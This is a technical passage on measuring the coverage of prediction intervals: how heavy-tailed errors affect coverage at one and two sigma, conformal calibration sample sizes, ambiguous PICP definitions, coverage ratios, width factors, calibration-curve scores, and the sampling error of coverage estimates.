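For many distributions, we can calculate the coverage of k standard deviations exactly. The Laplace distribution has a sharp peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, and its coverage is 1 − exp(−k√2). A uniform distribution from −a to a has σ = a/√3, so its coverage is k/√3 until that reaches 1. Student's t distribution is bell-shaped, and its tails get heavier as the degrees of freedom decrease. Every row of the table assumes that the mean and standard deviation are exactly right.

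| Error distribution | 1σ | 2σ | 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 68.3% | 95.4% | 99.7% |
| Laplace | 75.7% | 94.1% | 98.6% |
| Student's t, 4 degrees of freedom | 77.0% | 95.3% | 98.7% |
| Exponential | 86.5% | 95.0% | 98.2% |
| Uniform | 57.7% | 100% | 100% |

In *Redefining Standard Measurement Uncertainty*, Possolo and Bodnar write that 55.7% of a uniform distribution lies within one standard deviation of its mean, but the correct figure is 1/√3, or 57.7%. They also warn that a standard deviation can mislead about how spread out a distribution is.

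Coverage varies far more at one sigma than at two. With heavy tails, a few large errors contribute much of the variance, so σ is large compared with a typical error and the one-sigma interval covers too much. Far enough out, the extra large errors outnumber the Gaussian ones and coverage falls short. The two effects cancel somewhere in between. For a symmetric distribution close to a Gaussian, coverage changes by approximately

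−κ(k³ − 3k)φ(k)/12

where φ is the Gaussian density and κ is the excess kurtosis, a measure of tail weight that is zero for a Gaussian and positive for heavier tails. The change is zero at k = √3, or about 1.73. At k = 1 it is +0.040κ, and at k = 2 only −0.009κ, less than a quarter of the size. JCGM makes the same point about k = 1.732, which covers 91.7% of a Gaussian and is less sensitive than any other value to small departures from it.

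In *On the good reliability of an interval-based metric to validate prediction uncertainty*, Pernot (2024) calculated the coverage of ±1.96σ for Student's t distributions and found it within half a percentage point of 95% for more than about three degrees of freedom. Coverage at one and three sigma was further from its target. Pernot found the same pattern in real prediction errors from 33 datasets of materials properties, with random forest predictions and recalibrated uncertainties. At one sigma, coverage was above the 67% target in all 33. At two sigma, ten datasets had tails too heavy or outliers too extreme for a reliable test, and 18 of the other 23 passed. The remaining five had slightly too much coverage, at most 97%.

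High coverage at one sigma is therefore weak evidence that a model's standard deviations are too large, since heavy tails alone can cause it. Checking coverage at two sigma as well helps to distinguish heavy tails from wrong standard deviations. If a model's errors are Gaussian but its standard deviations are 10% too small, the intervals cover 63.2% at one sigma and 92.8% at two, so both fall short. With correct standard deviations and the t distribution in the table, the one-sigma interval covers far too much while the two-sigma interval is almost exactly right. Heavy tails and standard deviations that are too small can also occur together and partly cancel at one sigma, so coverage near the target there doesn't rule out either.

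*Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics* (Pernot, 2023) uses a synthetic example to show how assuming the wrong distribution shape can make good uncertainties look bad. The 5,000 errors followed a t distribution with four degrees of freedom, and each was paired with the correct standard deviation. The uncertainties passed tests of the variance but did not fully pass coverage tests that used Gaussian intervals. Using intervals from the correct t distribution solved the problem. In theory, a Gaussian 50% interval covers about 61% of such errors.

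### What holds for any shape

Chebyshev's inequality gives a lower limit on coverage for every distribution with a known mean and standard deviation σ. If a share s of the errors lie more than kσ from the mean, those errors contribute more than s × k²σ² to the variance. The total variance is σ², so s must be less than 1/k². This guarantees at least 75% coverage within two standard deviations of the mean, but gives no guarantee of coverage within one.

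Coverage can fall to the 75% limit, or very close to it. Suppose a model is exactly right for three quarters of patients, 20 mmHg too high for an eighth and 20 mmHg too low for another eighth. The standard deviation of its errors is 10 mmHg, so the wrong predictions are off by exactly two standard deviations. If those errors were slightly larger and slightly rarer, the two-standard-deviation interval would miss them all and coverage would be just over 75%.

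Few models have errors like that. If the distribution is unimodal (has a single peak), the guarantee at two sigma rises to 88.9%. In *A Distribution-Independent Bound on the Level of Confidence*, Estler recommends Chebyshev's inequality to metrologists because it needs only the standard uncertainty and the number of standard deviations. Both guarantees are below 95% at two sigma, so a user who needs 95% has to know more about the shape or check the coverage on data.

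Metrologists usually know roughly what distribution a result has. JCGM accepts two standard deviations as an interval of about 95% when the result combines many sources of uncertainty of comparable size and its standard deviation is well determined. The first condition makes the distribution approximately Gaussian, by the central limit theorem. The second matters because, by JCGM's table, an estimate with only five degrees of freedom needs 2.65 standard deviations to reach 95.45%, and two would cover slightly less than 90%. The errors of a neural network need not satisfy either condition. One badly recorded signal can dominate the error in a blood pressure estimate, and the network's predicted standard deviation is not guaranteed to be reliable.

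### How many calibration cases each level needs

Conformal prediction makes no assumption about the distribution's shape, but its interval is finite only if the required rank does not exceed the number of calibration cases, n. For a target p, n must therefore be at least p/(1 − p). *Distributional Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes* (2026) includes the rank condition in its definition of the quantile.

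| Target | Smallest n | Smallest n if each end is corrected separately |
|---|---|---|
| 68.27% (1σ) | 3 | 6 |
| 90% | 9 | 19 |
| 95% | 19 | 39 |
| 95.45% (2σ) | 21 | 43 |
| 99.73% (3σ) | 370 | 740 |

The last column applies to the version of conformalized quantile regression that guarantees each bound separately. Its target for each bound is higher, for example 97.72% for two sigma, so it needs about twice as many cases.

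With the 200 calibration patients from the earlier example, the rank is 138 at one sigma and 192 at two sigma. At three sigma it is 201, one more than the number of patients, so the interval is infinite. Even with 370 patients, the three-sigma interval would be poor, because a single misread cuff could set its width for everyone.

A Gaussian model has no such minimum and can output μ ± 3σ after being fitted to any number of cases, but the interval's coverage can be too low if the errors are not Gaussian. Laplace errors, for example, fall outside three standard deviations 1.4% of the time, about five times as often as the 0.27% given by the Gaussian formula.

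### Sigma-level or round targets

Targets of one or two standard deviations make it easy to compare quantile regression and conformal prediction with methods that output a standard deviation. A network that predicts μ and σ gives the interval μ ± σ directly, and a quantile network trained at 0.1587 and 0.8413 has the same target coverage, about 68%. The comparison would be just as fair at 90%, where the first network's interval is μ ± 1.645σ. Using one standard deviation avoids the multiplication and makes it easy to treat half the interval's width as a standard deviation, which is safe only when errors are close to Gaussian.

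Familiarity is probably a stronger reason. *Expanded Uncertainty*, a policy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes two standard deviations the default for reporting the institute's measurements and allows other multiples only to meet documented requirements. Several of Bench's co-authors work at the national metrology institutes of Britain, Germany and France, where this convention is routine. The habit is also common outside metrology. In *Unimaginative Uncertainty*, a blog post on forecasting, Recht (2026) complains that most prediction intervals come from assuming Gaussian data and going two standard deviations either way, and mentions quantiles of the observed errors as the alternative.

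Round targets are more common in work on prediction intervals themselves. Wibbeke and colleagues describe 95% as a common choice, and *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) used a 90% target for all nine conformal methods it compared. *PRecover 1.0* (2026), which uses conformalized quantile regression to estimate the rates of processes such as ice nucleation, also aimed for 90%. Its average PICP for instantaneous rates was 88.09%, about two percentage points short. A similar shortfall from the one-sigma target, such as a PICP of 66.4%, is harder to notice because the reader has to remember that the target is 68.27%.

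The choice between 95% and two sigma matters little for most users. The two levels differ by less than half a percentage point, and JCGM considers it impractical to distinguish between intervals whose levels differ by one or two percent. But the difference is detectable in a large test set. Among 57,600 recordings, it amounts to about 260, so authors should state the exact target and not write "2σ (95%)".

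A one-sigma target, about 68%, is much further from the usual round targets than a two-sigma target is. An interval that misses nearly a third of readings is of limited use to a doctor deciding whether a patient needs treatment. Checking its coverage does test the middle of the distribution, which checking a 95% interval hardly does, but a 50% interval would work for that too.

In 2022, Pernot tested intervals for computational chemistry at the round levels of 50%, 75% and 95%. Users are normally interested in high coverage, and Pernot saw little practical value in checking low-probability intervals. The 50% level corresponds to the interquartile range, the middle half of the distribution. Pernot did not assume a Gaussian because the errors have no typical shape. Rounding in computer arithmetic can produce non-Gaussian errors, and the errors from fitted parameters depend on how the model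 uses those parameters. Errors from the approximations in a chemical model can have any distribution and don't shrink as the reference data grow. They are often the largest part of the total, and an earlier study had found them mostly unimodal, with varying degrees of asymmetry.

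## The ratio of achieved to target coverage

A PICP of 0.70 is close to a one-sigma target but far below a two-sigma target. To put both levels on one scale, Bench and colleagues divide each PICP by its target:

coverage ratio = PICP / target coverage

A ratio of 1 means the intervals covered exactly the intended share of observations. Intervals with a ratio below 1 are overconfident, and those with a ratio above 1 are underconfident. If one-sigma intervals, which have a target coverage of 0.6826, contain 640 of 1,000 blood pressure readings, PICP is 0.64 and the ratio is 0.64/0.6826, or 0.94. If they contain 740 readings, the ratio is 1.08.

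### Two quantities called PICP

Bench and colleagues call this ratio PICP and give its optimal value as 1. Harris, Bench and colleagues (2026), in *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models*, instead define PICP as the raw fraction, which should be close to the target. This later guide comes from the same research project and has several of the same authors.

A table entry of 0.98 is therefore ambiguous at two sigma, where the target coverage is 95.44%. If 0.98 is the raw fraction, the intervals cover 98% of readings and are too wide. If it is the ratio of achieved to target coverage, they cover only 93.5% and are too narrow.

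Any reported coverage value above 1 must be a ratio. One-sigma values also usually distinguish raw fractions from ratios, because the fractions should be near 0.68 and the ratios near 1. If a table has only two-sigma values, all slightly below 1, the reader has to look up the definition.

### How the scale changes with the target

PICP cannot exceed 1, so the coverage ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the target. This maximum is 1.465 for a one-sigma target and 1.048 for a two-sigma target.

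The same ratio also means different things for the misses. Write r for the ratio and p for the target. The miss rate is then 1 − rp, where the target allows 1 − p. Dividing the first by the second gives

miss-rate ratio = 1 + (1 − r) × p/(1 − p)

The last factor is 2.15 at one sigma and 20.9 at two. With a ratio of 0.98, one-sigma intervals miss 33.1% of readings instead of 31.7%, about 4% more than intended. Two-sigma intervals with the same ratio miss 6.5% instead of 4.6%, about 42% more.

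| Target | Highest possible ratio | Extra misses at a ratio of 0.98 | Width error at 0.98, for Gaussian errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.000 | 2% | 2% too narrow |
| 68.26% (1σ) | 1.465 | 4% | 3% too narrow |
| 90% | 1.111 | 18% | 5% too narrow |
| 95.44% (2σ) | 1.048 | 42% | 8% too narrow |
| 99% | 1.010 | 198% | 16% too narrow |

A ratio of 0.98 is a minor fault when the target coverage is one sigma (about 68%) but a serious one when the target is 99%, because the intervals then miss almost three times as often as intended.

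The low ceiling also makes the two-sigma ratio less sensitive to intervals that are too wide than to intervals that are too narrow. If the errors are Gaussian, the ratio is 1.048, just below the ceiling, when every two-sigma interval is twice as wide as it should be, and 0.715 when every interval is half as wide as it should be. At one sigma the same two mistakes give 1.398 and 0.561, which are about equally far from 1. A reader who scans a two-sigma column for large deviations will therefore find intervals that are much too narrow but may overlook intervals that are much too wide.

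### From a ratio to a width error

An analyst who finds a ratio of 0.93 will want to know how much wider the intervals should be. This has a simple answer if the errors are Gaussian, the intervals are centred correctly and all of them are too wide or too narrow by the same factor, w. An interval meant to reach k standard deviations then actually reaches wk, so

PICP = 2Φ(wk) − 1

If the intervals are 10% too narrow, w is 0.9, and the ratio is 0.926 at one sigma and 0.972 at two. The same mistake in the standard deviations looks much smaller at two sigma.

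Solving the equation for w gives the width factor:

w = Φ⁻¹((1 + PICP)/2) / k

For a 90% target, k is 1.645. The formula uses the raw PICP, so the analyst must first multiply a published ratio by its target. Dividing the interval widths by the width factor w corrects them, so intervals with a w of 0.9 should become about 11% wider.

Near the ceiling, small changes in the ratio correspond to large changes in interval width. Under a Gaussian distribution, a ratio of 1.03 at two sigma means the intervals are 19% too wide, and a ratio of 1.04 means they are 34% too wide. At one sigma, a ratio of 1.04 means they are only 6% too wide. At the ceiling, the width would be infinite, because no finite interval covers all of a Gaussian distribution.

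The formula gives a single width factor even when the interval widths are off by different factors. If half of the intervals are 10% too narrow and the other half 10% too wide, the one-sigma ratio is 0.997 and the width factor is 0.995. Both are close to the ideal value of 1, although every interval has the wrong width.

### Using two levels to separate scale from shape

When a model's one-sigma and two-sigma intervals come from the same predicted standard deviation, comparing their width factors shows whether the errors fit a Gaussian. If they do, the factors should agree apart from sampling error. If the errors have heavy tails, the one-sigma factor will be larger.

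The table gives the ratios and width factors for five combinations of errors and intervals. "Correct width" means the intervals reach exactly one or two true standard deviations on either side of the prediction.

| Errors | Intervals | Ratio, 1σ | Ratio, 2σ | Width factor, 1σ | Width factor, 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 10% too narrow | 0.926 | 0.972 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Gaussian | Correct width, centre off by half a standard deviation | 0.915 | 0.971 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
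| Student's t, 4 degrees of freedom | Correct width | 1.128 | 0.998 | 1.20 | 0.99 |
| Student's t, 4 degrees of freedom | 10% too narrow | 1.066 | 0.981 | 1.10 | 0.93 |
| Student's t, 10 degrees of freedom | 7% too wide | 1.085 | 1.008 | 1.13 | 1.04 |

The last row reproduces a result from one of the networks that Bench and colleagues tested, which had ratios of 1.085 at one sigma and 1.008 at two sigma for systolic pressure. Under the Gaussian formula, these ratios correspond to intervals about 13% and 4% too wide, so no single rescaling of a Gaussian fits both. If the errors were Gaussian and the intervals 13% too wide at both levels, the two-sigma ratio would be 1.023. If they were 4% too wide, the one-sigma ratio would be only about 1.03.

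Intervals that are 7% too wide, with moderately heavy-tailed errors, would explain both ratios. A t distribution is a reasonable model for the errors, since Pernot found that it fitted errors divided by their predicted uncertainties very well in 31 of 33 materials datasets. But the match does not prove this explanation, because it fits only two ratios by adjusting two quantities, the interval width and the tail weight. Measuring coverage at a third level, such as three sigma, would test it. There, this explanation implies about five misses in 1,000, while Gaussian errors with intervals 4% to 13% too wide imply at most two.

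Bench and colleagues interpret one-sigma ratios above 1 as overestimated uncertainty. The one-sigma intervals are too wide, but the standard deviations may not be overestimated, because heavy tails alone can raise the ratio, as in the table's third row. Shrinking all the widths to bring the one-sigma ratio down to 1 would make the two-sigma intervals overconfident.

Comparing width factors can fail to distinguish off-centre intervals from narrow ones. In the first two rows of the table, predictions that are off by half a standard deviation have almost the same ratios at both levels as intervals that are 10% too narrow. Counting the misses at each end separately distinguishes the two cases. At the two-sigma level, about 3.6% of readings fall beyond each end of the narrow intervals, while 6.7% fall beyond one end of the off-centre intervals and 0.6% beyond the other.

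The comparison is also less informative for quantile regression and conformal prediction. Both methods compute the interval for each level separately, so the two intervals do not share a standard deviation whose error would affect both. If a quantile network has a ratio of 0.95 at one sigma and 1.01 at two sigma, it may have learned one pair of quantiles better than the other.

### Coverage differences and miss rates

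Some authors subtract the target from PICP instead of dividing by it. *Development and Evaluation of Conformal Prediction Methods for QSAR* (2023), a paper on models that predict the properties of molecules from their structure, calls the difference the coverage error. It gives the example of a 95% interval that covers 85% of cases and reports the difference as 10%, though by the paper's own definition it should be −10%. The sign matters because it shows whether the intervals should be wider or narrower. Wibbeke and colleagues use the absolute difference so that a lower value is always better, but this loses the direction of the error.

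The 10% in that example is 10 percentage points. The coverage ratio is 0.895, a shortfall of 10.5%, and the miss-rate ratio is 3, since 15% of cases fall outside the intervals instead of 5%. All three measures describe the same intervals, but a reader would probably find the miss-rate ratio the most alarming.

For the network with ratios of 1.085 and 1.008, the choice of measure changes how the two levels compare.

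| Measure | 1σ | 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage ratio | 1.085 | 1.008 |
| PICP minus target | +5.8 points | +0.8 points |
| Miss-rate ratio | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Width factor, Gaussian errors | 1.13 | 1.04 |

The two-sigma intervals are far closer to their target than the one-sigma intervals when measured by the coverage ratio or by the difference between achieved and target coverage. But the miss-rate ratios are about equally far from 1, with 18% fewer misses than intended at one sigma and 17% fewer at two sigma.

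The difference has the advantage of a fixed unit, so −2 points means 20 more misses than intended per 1,000 readings at any target. The miss-rate ratio is better for comparing how often intervals fail, but at high targets it depends on few misses, so chance affects it more.

These measures also respond differently to a width error. With Gaussian errors, making intervals 1% narrower lowers PICP by 0.48 points at one sigma and 0.22 points at two, but increases the number of misses by 1.5% at one sigma and 4.7% at two. The drop in PICP is largest at one sigma because, for an interval of ±k sigma, it is proportional to kφ(k), where φ is the Gaussian density, and this product peaks at k = 1.

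### Summaries over many levels

With a full predictive distribution, an analyst can plot the observed share of outcomes against the predicted probability at many levels. For a calibrated model, this calibration curve follows the diagonal. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, proposed a score for the distance between the two, which Bench and colleagues call the coverage calibration error (CCE):

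CCE = Σ wⱼ(pⱼ − p̂ⱼ)²

Here pⱼ is one of the chosen probabilities, p̂ⱼ is the share of observations at or below the predicted pⱼ-quantile, and wⱼ is a weight, not a width factor. Kuleshov and colleagues set all the weights to 1 in their experiments. Bench and colleagues do the same.

If the errors are again Gaussian and the predicted standard deviations are 10% too small, only 87.6% of observations lie at or below the predicted 90% quantile. This level therefore adds (0.900 − 0.876)², or about 0.0006, to the CCE. The nine levels from 10% to 90% give a total of 0.0033. With 99 levels, from 1% to 99%, the same predictions would have a CCE of about 0.034, ten times as large.

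CCEs are therefore comparable only if they use the same levels and the same form of the score. The form varies even within papers. Bench and colleagues describe the CCE as an average in their overview of metrics, but their formula with weights of 1 gives a sum, as does the formula in the guide by Harris and colleagues. Pernot takes the square root of the sum. Wibbeke and colleagues also describe a version that takes the square root of the average. In the nine-level example, this version gives 0.019, so the observed share is typically off by about two percentage points.

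Comparing results before and after a correction avoids most of these problems, because the levels stay the same. Kuleshov and colleagues tested a correction that relabels each quantile by how often outcomes fall below it. If only 80 of 100 outcomes lie below a model's 95% quantile, their method treats that value as the 80% quantile. For Bayesian linear regression, the correction lowered the calibration error on six of eight datasets and raised it slightly on the other two.

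The miscalibration area is the area between the calibration curve and the diagonal. *Calibration and generalizability of probabilistic models on low-data chemical datasets with DIONYSUS* (2022) uses its absolute value, with 0 for perfect calibration. The area depends much less on the number of levels than a sum does, but it depends on what the analyst plots as the curve. If the standard deviations are 10% too small, the area is 0.017 when each point is the share of outcomes below a quantile, and 0.033 when each point is the coverage of a central interval.

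*Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) notes that the sign of the area can show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. This works for central intervals, since the whole curve lies below the diagonal when Gaussian intervals are too narrow. With single quantiles, the same overconfidence puts the curve above the diagonal for low probabilities and below it for high ones. If the errors are symmetric, the two parts cancel and the signed area is zero.

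The same review warns that the area mixes errors in the size of the uncertainty with errors in the shape of the distribution, and Pernot made a similar point about calibration curves in 2023. As a result, a model with correct standard deviations can score worse than one whose standard deviations are too small. For example, if a model predicts Gaussians with exactly the right standard deviations but the errors follow a t distribution with four degrees of freedom, the nine-level CCE is 0.0135. That is four times its value for Gaussian errors and predicted standard deviations 10% too small, and the area between the central-interval curve and the diagonal is about twice as large.

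For quantile regression and conformal prediction, the CCE that Bench and colleagues report therefore partly reflects the Gaussian assumption they use to convert intervals into distributions. The expectation of coverage probability error, which Wibbeke and colleagues attribute to Cui and colleagues, can be used instead and needs only intervals. It is the average absolute difference between PICP and target over the available levels. For the network in the earlier example, it is the average of 5.8 and 0.8 points, or 3.3 points.

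Some papers also report the largest gap between the curve and the diagonal. *Evaluating Scalable Uncertainty Estimation Methods for DNN-Based Molecular Property Prediction* (2019) uses both the average and the maximum gap, and *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation in Atomistic Machine Learning* (2024) describes the maximum as the worst-case error. For intervals that are 10% too narrow, the largest gap is 5.1 percentage points and occurs at a target coverage of about 70%, close to the one-sigma level.

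A good score at every level does not show that the uncertainties carry information about individual cases. *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (2019) assigned random uncertainties, unrelated to the errors, to the predictions of a model that locates objects in images. After the correction by Kuleshov and colleagues, the calibration curve was almost perfect. The correction only has to match the overall share of outcomes inside the intervals to the target at each level, which it can do regardless of which cases have the wide intervals.

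### Averaging ratios

Papers often average coverage over several models or outputs, so errors in opposite directions cancel. Two one-sigma ratios of 0.80 and 1.20 average to 1, although one set of intervals covers 55% of readings and the other 82%. At two sigma, the ratio cannot exceed 1.048, so it takes at least five ratios close to that maximum to offset one of 0.80. If coverage varies widely between models, the average two-sigma ratio is therefore likely to fall below 1, even if as many models cover too much as too little.

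The same problem arises with averages of PICP. For example, *PRecover 1.0* reports an average of 88.09% for instantaneous process rates and 86.95% for accumulated rates. The target is 90%, so the ratios are 0.979 and 0.966, with 19% and 31% more misses than intended. An average of 88% could come from ten rates that all have 88% coverage, or from five with 96% and five with 80%. The paper also lists the separate results, which a reader needs to distinguish between these cases. Averaging the absolute distance from the target would prevent values above and below it from cancelling out, and giving the lowest and highest values would also show the direction of the errors.

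*Uncertainty quantification by direct propagation of shallow ensembles* (2024) points out that overconfident and underconfident parts of the data can also cancel out within a single PICP. Wibbeke and colleagues tested this with artificial predictions whose standard deviations were correct. When they multiplied all the standard deviations by 0.9, the measures that compare coverage at several levels, including the CCE, almost always worsened. When they used factors ranging from 0.9 to 1.1, some of these measures improved.

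### Choosing a measure

If a paper reports PICP and the exact target for each level, readers can calculate any single-level measure. A ratio is enough only if the paper also gives the target. The best measure to quote depends on what the reader wants to know.

| Question | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Did the intervals meet their target? | PICP beside its target, or the coverage ratio |
| How many more readings per 1,000 fall outside than intended? | PICP minus target |
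| How much more often do the intervals fail than intended? | Miss-rate ratio |
| How much wider or narrower should the intervals be? | Width factor, if errors are close to Gaussian |
| Is the standard deviation wrong, or the assumed shape? | Width factors at two or more levels |
| Which of several full distributions matches the outcomes best overall? | CCE or miscalibration area, calculated in the same way for each |
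| At which level is the coverage worst? | Largest gap on the calibration curve |

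## How much of a deviation is chance

All of these measures come from a finite test set, so another test set of the same size would give slightly different values. Even intervals with exactly the right coverage will often have a ratio of 0.98 or 1.02. The amount the ratio can vary by chance depends on the number of test cases, whether they are independent, and the calibration set if the method uses one.

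### The standard error of the ratio

Suppose the intervals are fixed, the test cases are independent, and each observation has probability p of falling inside its interval. A case then counts as 1 with probability p and as 0 otherwise, which gives it a variance of p(1 − p). The variances of independent cases add up, so the number of cases inside has variance Np(1 − p). PICP is that number divided by N, so its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N). The coverage ratio divides PICP by p once more:

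standard error of the ratio = √((1 − p)/(pN))

About 95% of the ratios from correct intervals lie within 1.96 standard errors of 1.

| Test cases | Standard error, 1σ | 95% range, 1σ | Standard error, 2σ | 95% range, 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.068 | 0.866 to 1.134 | 0.022 | 0.957 to 1.043 |
| 1,000 | 0.022 | 0.958 to 1.042 | 0.007 | 0.986 to 1.014 |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.987 to 1.013 | 0.002 | 0.996 to 1.004 |

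With 1,000 cases, a ratio of 0.98 is unremarkable at one sigma, but at two sigma it is almost three standard errors below 1.

The two-sigma ratio has a smaller standard error than the one-sigma ratio, but it also changes less when the intervals are too wide or too narrow, so it is only a slightly better test of interval width. If Gaussian intervals are 10% too narrow, the expected ratio with 1,000 cases is 3.5 standard errors below 1 at one sigma and 4.0 at two.

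If a paper reports 40 ratios, about two of them should fall outside the 95% range by chance, even if every interval has the right coverage. So if the worst ratio in a long table is just outside the range, that is weak evidence that its interval has the wrong coverage.

### The Wilson interval and Pernot's test

The same reasoning gives a confidence interval for the true coverage. The textbook version, the Wald interval, calculates the standard error from the observed PICP and extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of that PICP. It fails when PICP is near 0 or 1. If all of 50 test readings lie inside their intervals, PICP is 1, the estimated standard error is 0, and the Wald interval runs from 1 to 1, even though 50 readings can't prove that the intervals never miss. Pernot (2022), in *Prediction uncertainty validation for computational chemists*, writes that experts disagree about the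 best replacement but all agree on avoiding the Wald interval.

The Wilson interval uses the standard error that each candidate value would imply. It contains every p for which

|PICP − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/N)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, whose two solutions are the limits. Writing c for PICP, they are

[c + z²/(2N) ± z√(c(1 − c)/N + z²/(4N²))] / (1 + z²/N)

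For 50 out of 50, the interval runs from 0.929 to 1, so a true coverage of 95% is still plausible.

Pernot tests calibration by checking whether the target lies inside the confidence interval of the PICP. In the earlier example with 640 of 1,000 readings inside one-sigma intervals, the Wilson interval runs from 0.610 to 0.669. The target of 0.6826 lies outside, so chance is unlikely to explain the ratio of 0.94. Dividing the limits by the target gives an interval of 0.89 to 0.98 for the ratio.

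A method can pass the test without having good coverage. The zero-point energy intervals that Pernot checked contained 91 of 99 values, which gives a Wilson interval for the coverage of 0.85 to 0.96. This range includes the target of 0.95, but a method with a true coverage of 0.87 could easily have produced the same count.

### How many cases a test needs

The power of a test is its probability of rejecting the target when the true coverage differs from it. Analysts commonly aim for a power of 0.8. Pernot calculates that distinguishing a coverage of 0.99 from a target of 0.95 with that power takes at least 150 cases, and therefore tests coverage within subgroups of about 150 cases each.

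That figure matches the plain Wilson interval, which has a power of 0.81 with 150 cases. By default, Pernot uses a version with a continuity correction, which widens the interval slightly because a count can only change in whole cases. With this correction, the power is only 0.56 with 150 cases, and reaching 0.8 takes 187 cases.

Power also doesn't rise steadily with the size of the test set, because misses come in whole numbers. With the plain interval and between 142 and 172 cases, the test rejects a target of 0.95 as too low only if there are two misses or fewer. More than two misses become more likely as the test set grows, so power falls from 0.83 to 0.75 over that range. At 173 cases the test can reject with three misses, and power jumps to 0.90. Such oscillation is one reason experts have not settled on a single best interval.

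Telling 0.90 from a target of 0.95 takes about 200 cases according to Pernot, and telling 0.45 from 0.50 takes about 800. For other values, a normal approximation gives

N ≈ [(1.96√(p(1 − p)) + 0.84√(c(1 − c)))/(c − p)]²

where c is now the true coverage and p the target.

| True state of the intervals | Cases needed, 1σ | Cases needed, 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of 0.95 | 1,500 | 190 |
| Ratio of 0.98 | 9,200 | 1,000 |
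| Gaussian errors, intervals 5% too narrow | 2,800 | 2,600 |

The last row is the fairest comparison between the levels, because it describes the same fault at both.

With a very large test set, the test can reject a method over a difference that hardly any user would care about. With 50,000 independent cases, for example, it would reject a 95% target if PICP were 94.7%. In the 2024 study of 33 materials datasets, Pernot accepted a method if the confidence interval overlapped the range from 0.945 to 0.955. This margin allows for the error from using 1.96 standard deviations for every dataset, which shifts the coverage of t-distributed errors by at most 0.005 unless their tails are very heavy. A doctor or an engineer could instead choose the margin based on the consequences of extra misses.

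### The calibration set as a second source of chance

The standard error above treats the intervals as fixed. In conformal prediction, the intervals depend on the calibration set, so coverage would vary somewhat around the target even with an infinite test set.

The size of this variation follows from the rank argument behind the guarantee. Let Q again be the calibration score with rank k among n, and let F(s) be the probability that a new case has a score of at most s. For a given calibration set, the true coverage is F(Q). If the scores are independent and have a continuous distribution, applying F to them turns them into n random numbers spread uniformly between 0 and 1. The true coverage is then the k-th smallest of n uniform numbers, whatever the model and the data. It lies below a value x exactly when at least k of the n numbers do, which is a binomial probability. The resulting distribution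 is the Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k, and

mean = k/(n + 1)

variance = k(n + 1 − k)/((n + 1)²(n + 2))

For a 90% target, 100 calibration cases give k = 91 and a standard deviation of coverage of 3.0 percentage points. With 1,000 cases, k is 901 and the standard deviation is 0.95 points. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) concludes that about 1,000 calibration cases are enough for most purposes, since coverage then typically lies between 88% and 92%.

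Statisticians knew the underlying result in the 1940s from work on intervals meant to contain a stated share of a population. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, applied it to split conformal prediction in its binomial form and explained the link to the Beta distribution in an appendix. Angelopoulos and Bates credit Vovk with the Beta law in their tutorial. Hulsman (2022), in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*, considers that Vovk only hinted at the law and that the tutorial stated it without proof. Hulsman's paper gives a proof that allows for tied scores. With ties, coverage tends to be higher than the Beta law gives, never lower.

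Users can reduce chance deviations in coverage by using more calibration cases. Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, calculated that a 90% target needs 128 calibration cases to keep coverage within five percentage points with 95% probability, and 3,448 to keep it within one point. By the same calculation, a one-sigma target (about 68%) would need about 8,300 cases to stay within one point, because coverage varies more when the target is closer to 50%.

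### Adding the test-set error

A reported PICP for a conformal method contains both kinds of chance. The calibration set determines the true coverage through the Beta distribution, and the test set then produces a binomial count around it. The combination is the beta-binomial distribution. Angelopoulos and Bates give its variance, which for a single test set of N cases can be written as

[c(1 − c)/N] × [1 + (N − 1)/(n + 2)], where c = k/(n + 1)

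The variance of the coverage ratio is approximately p(1 − p)(1/N + 1/n), so the numbers of calibration and test cases affect it about equally. The table gives the standard deviation.

| Source of chance | 1σ | 90% | 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 test cases, fixed intervals | 0.022 | 0.011 | 0.007 |
| 100 calibration cases, infinite test set | 0.067 | 0.033 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 calibration cases, infinite test set | 0.022 | 0.011 | 0.007 |
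| 100 calibration and 1,000 test cases | 0.071 | 0.034 | 0.021 |
| 1,000 calibration and 1,000 test cases | 0.030 | 0.015 | 0.010 |

With only 100 calibration cases, the coverage of a particular set of intervals may be several percentage points from the target. A larger test set measures that coverage more precisely but does not bring it closer to the target. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) treats the part of the deviation due to the finite test set as negligible from about a million test cases.

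Marques derived the beta-binomial law directly from ranks, without assuming that the data are independent. If j of the first m test cases lie inside their intervals, the next one does so with probability (k + j)/(n + m + 1). With 100 calibration cases and a 90% target, this is 91/101, or 90.1%, before any test. If the intervals then cover only 80 of 100 test cases, the probability for the next case drops to 171/201, or 85.1%. The test cases are not independent of each other because they all share the same Q, and a run of misses suggests that this Q is too small. (The theorems in Marques's paper print the second Beta parameter as α(n + 1) rounded up, but the proof correctly rounds it down.)

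The coverage of quantile regression without a conformal step also varies with the random sample used for training. No comparable general law gives the size of that variation, so researchers have to measure it by training on several samples.

### Why a ratio below 1 need not break the guarantee

The conformal guarantee averages over calibration sets. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) describes it as controlling only the mean of the Beta distribution of coverage, while the lower tail shows how often a calibration set gives coverage well below the target. Coverage somewhat below the target is common. With a 90% target, the true coverage is below 90% for about 45% of calibration sets with 100 cases and about 48% of those with 1,000.

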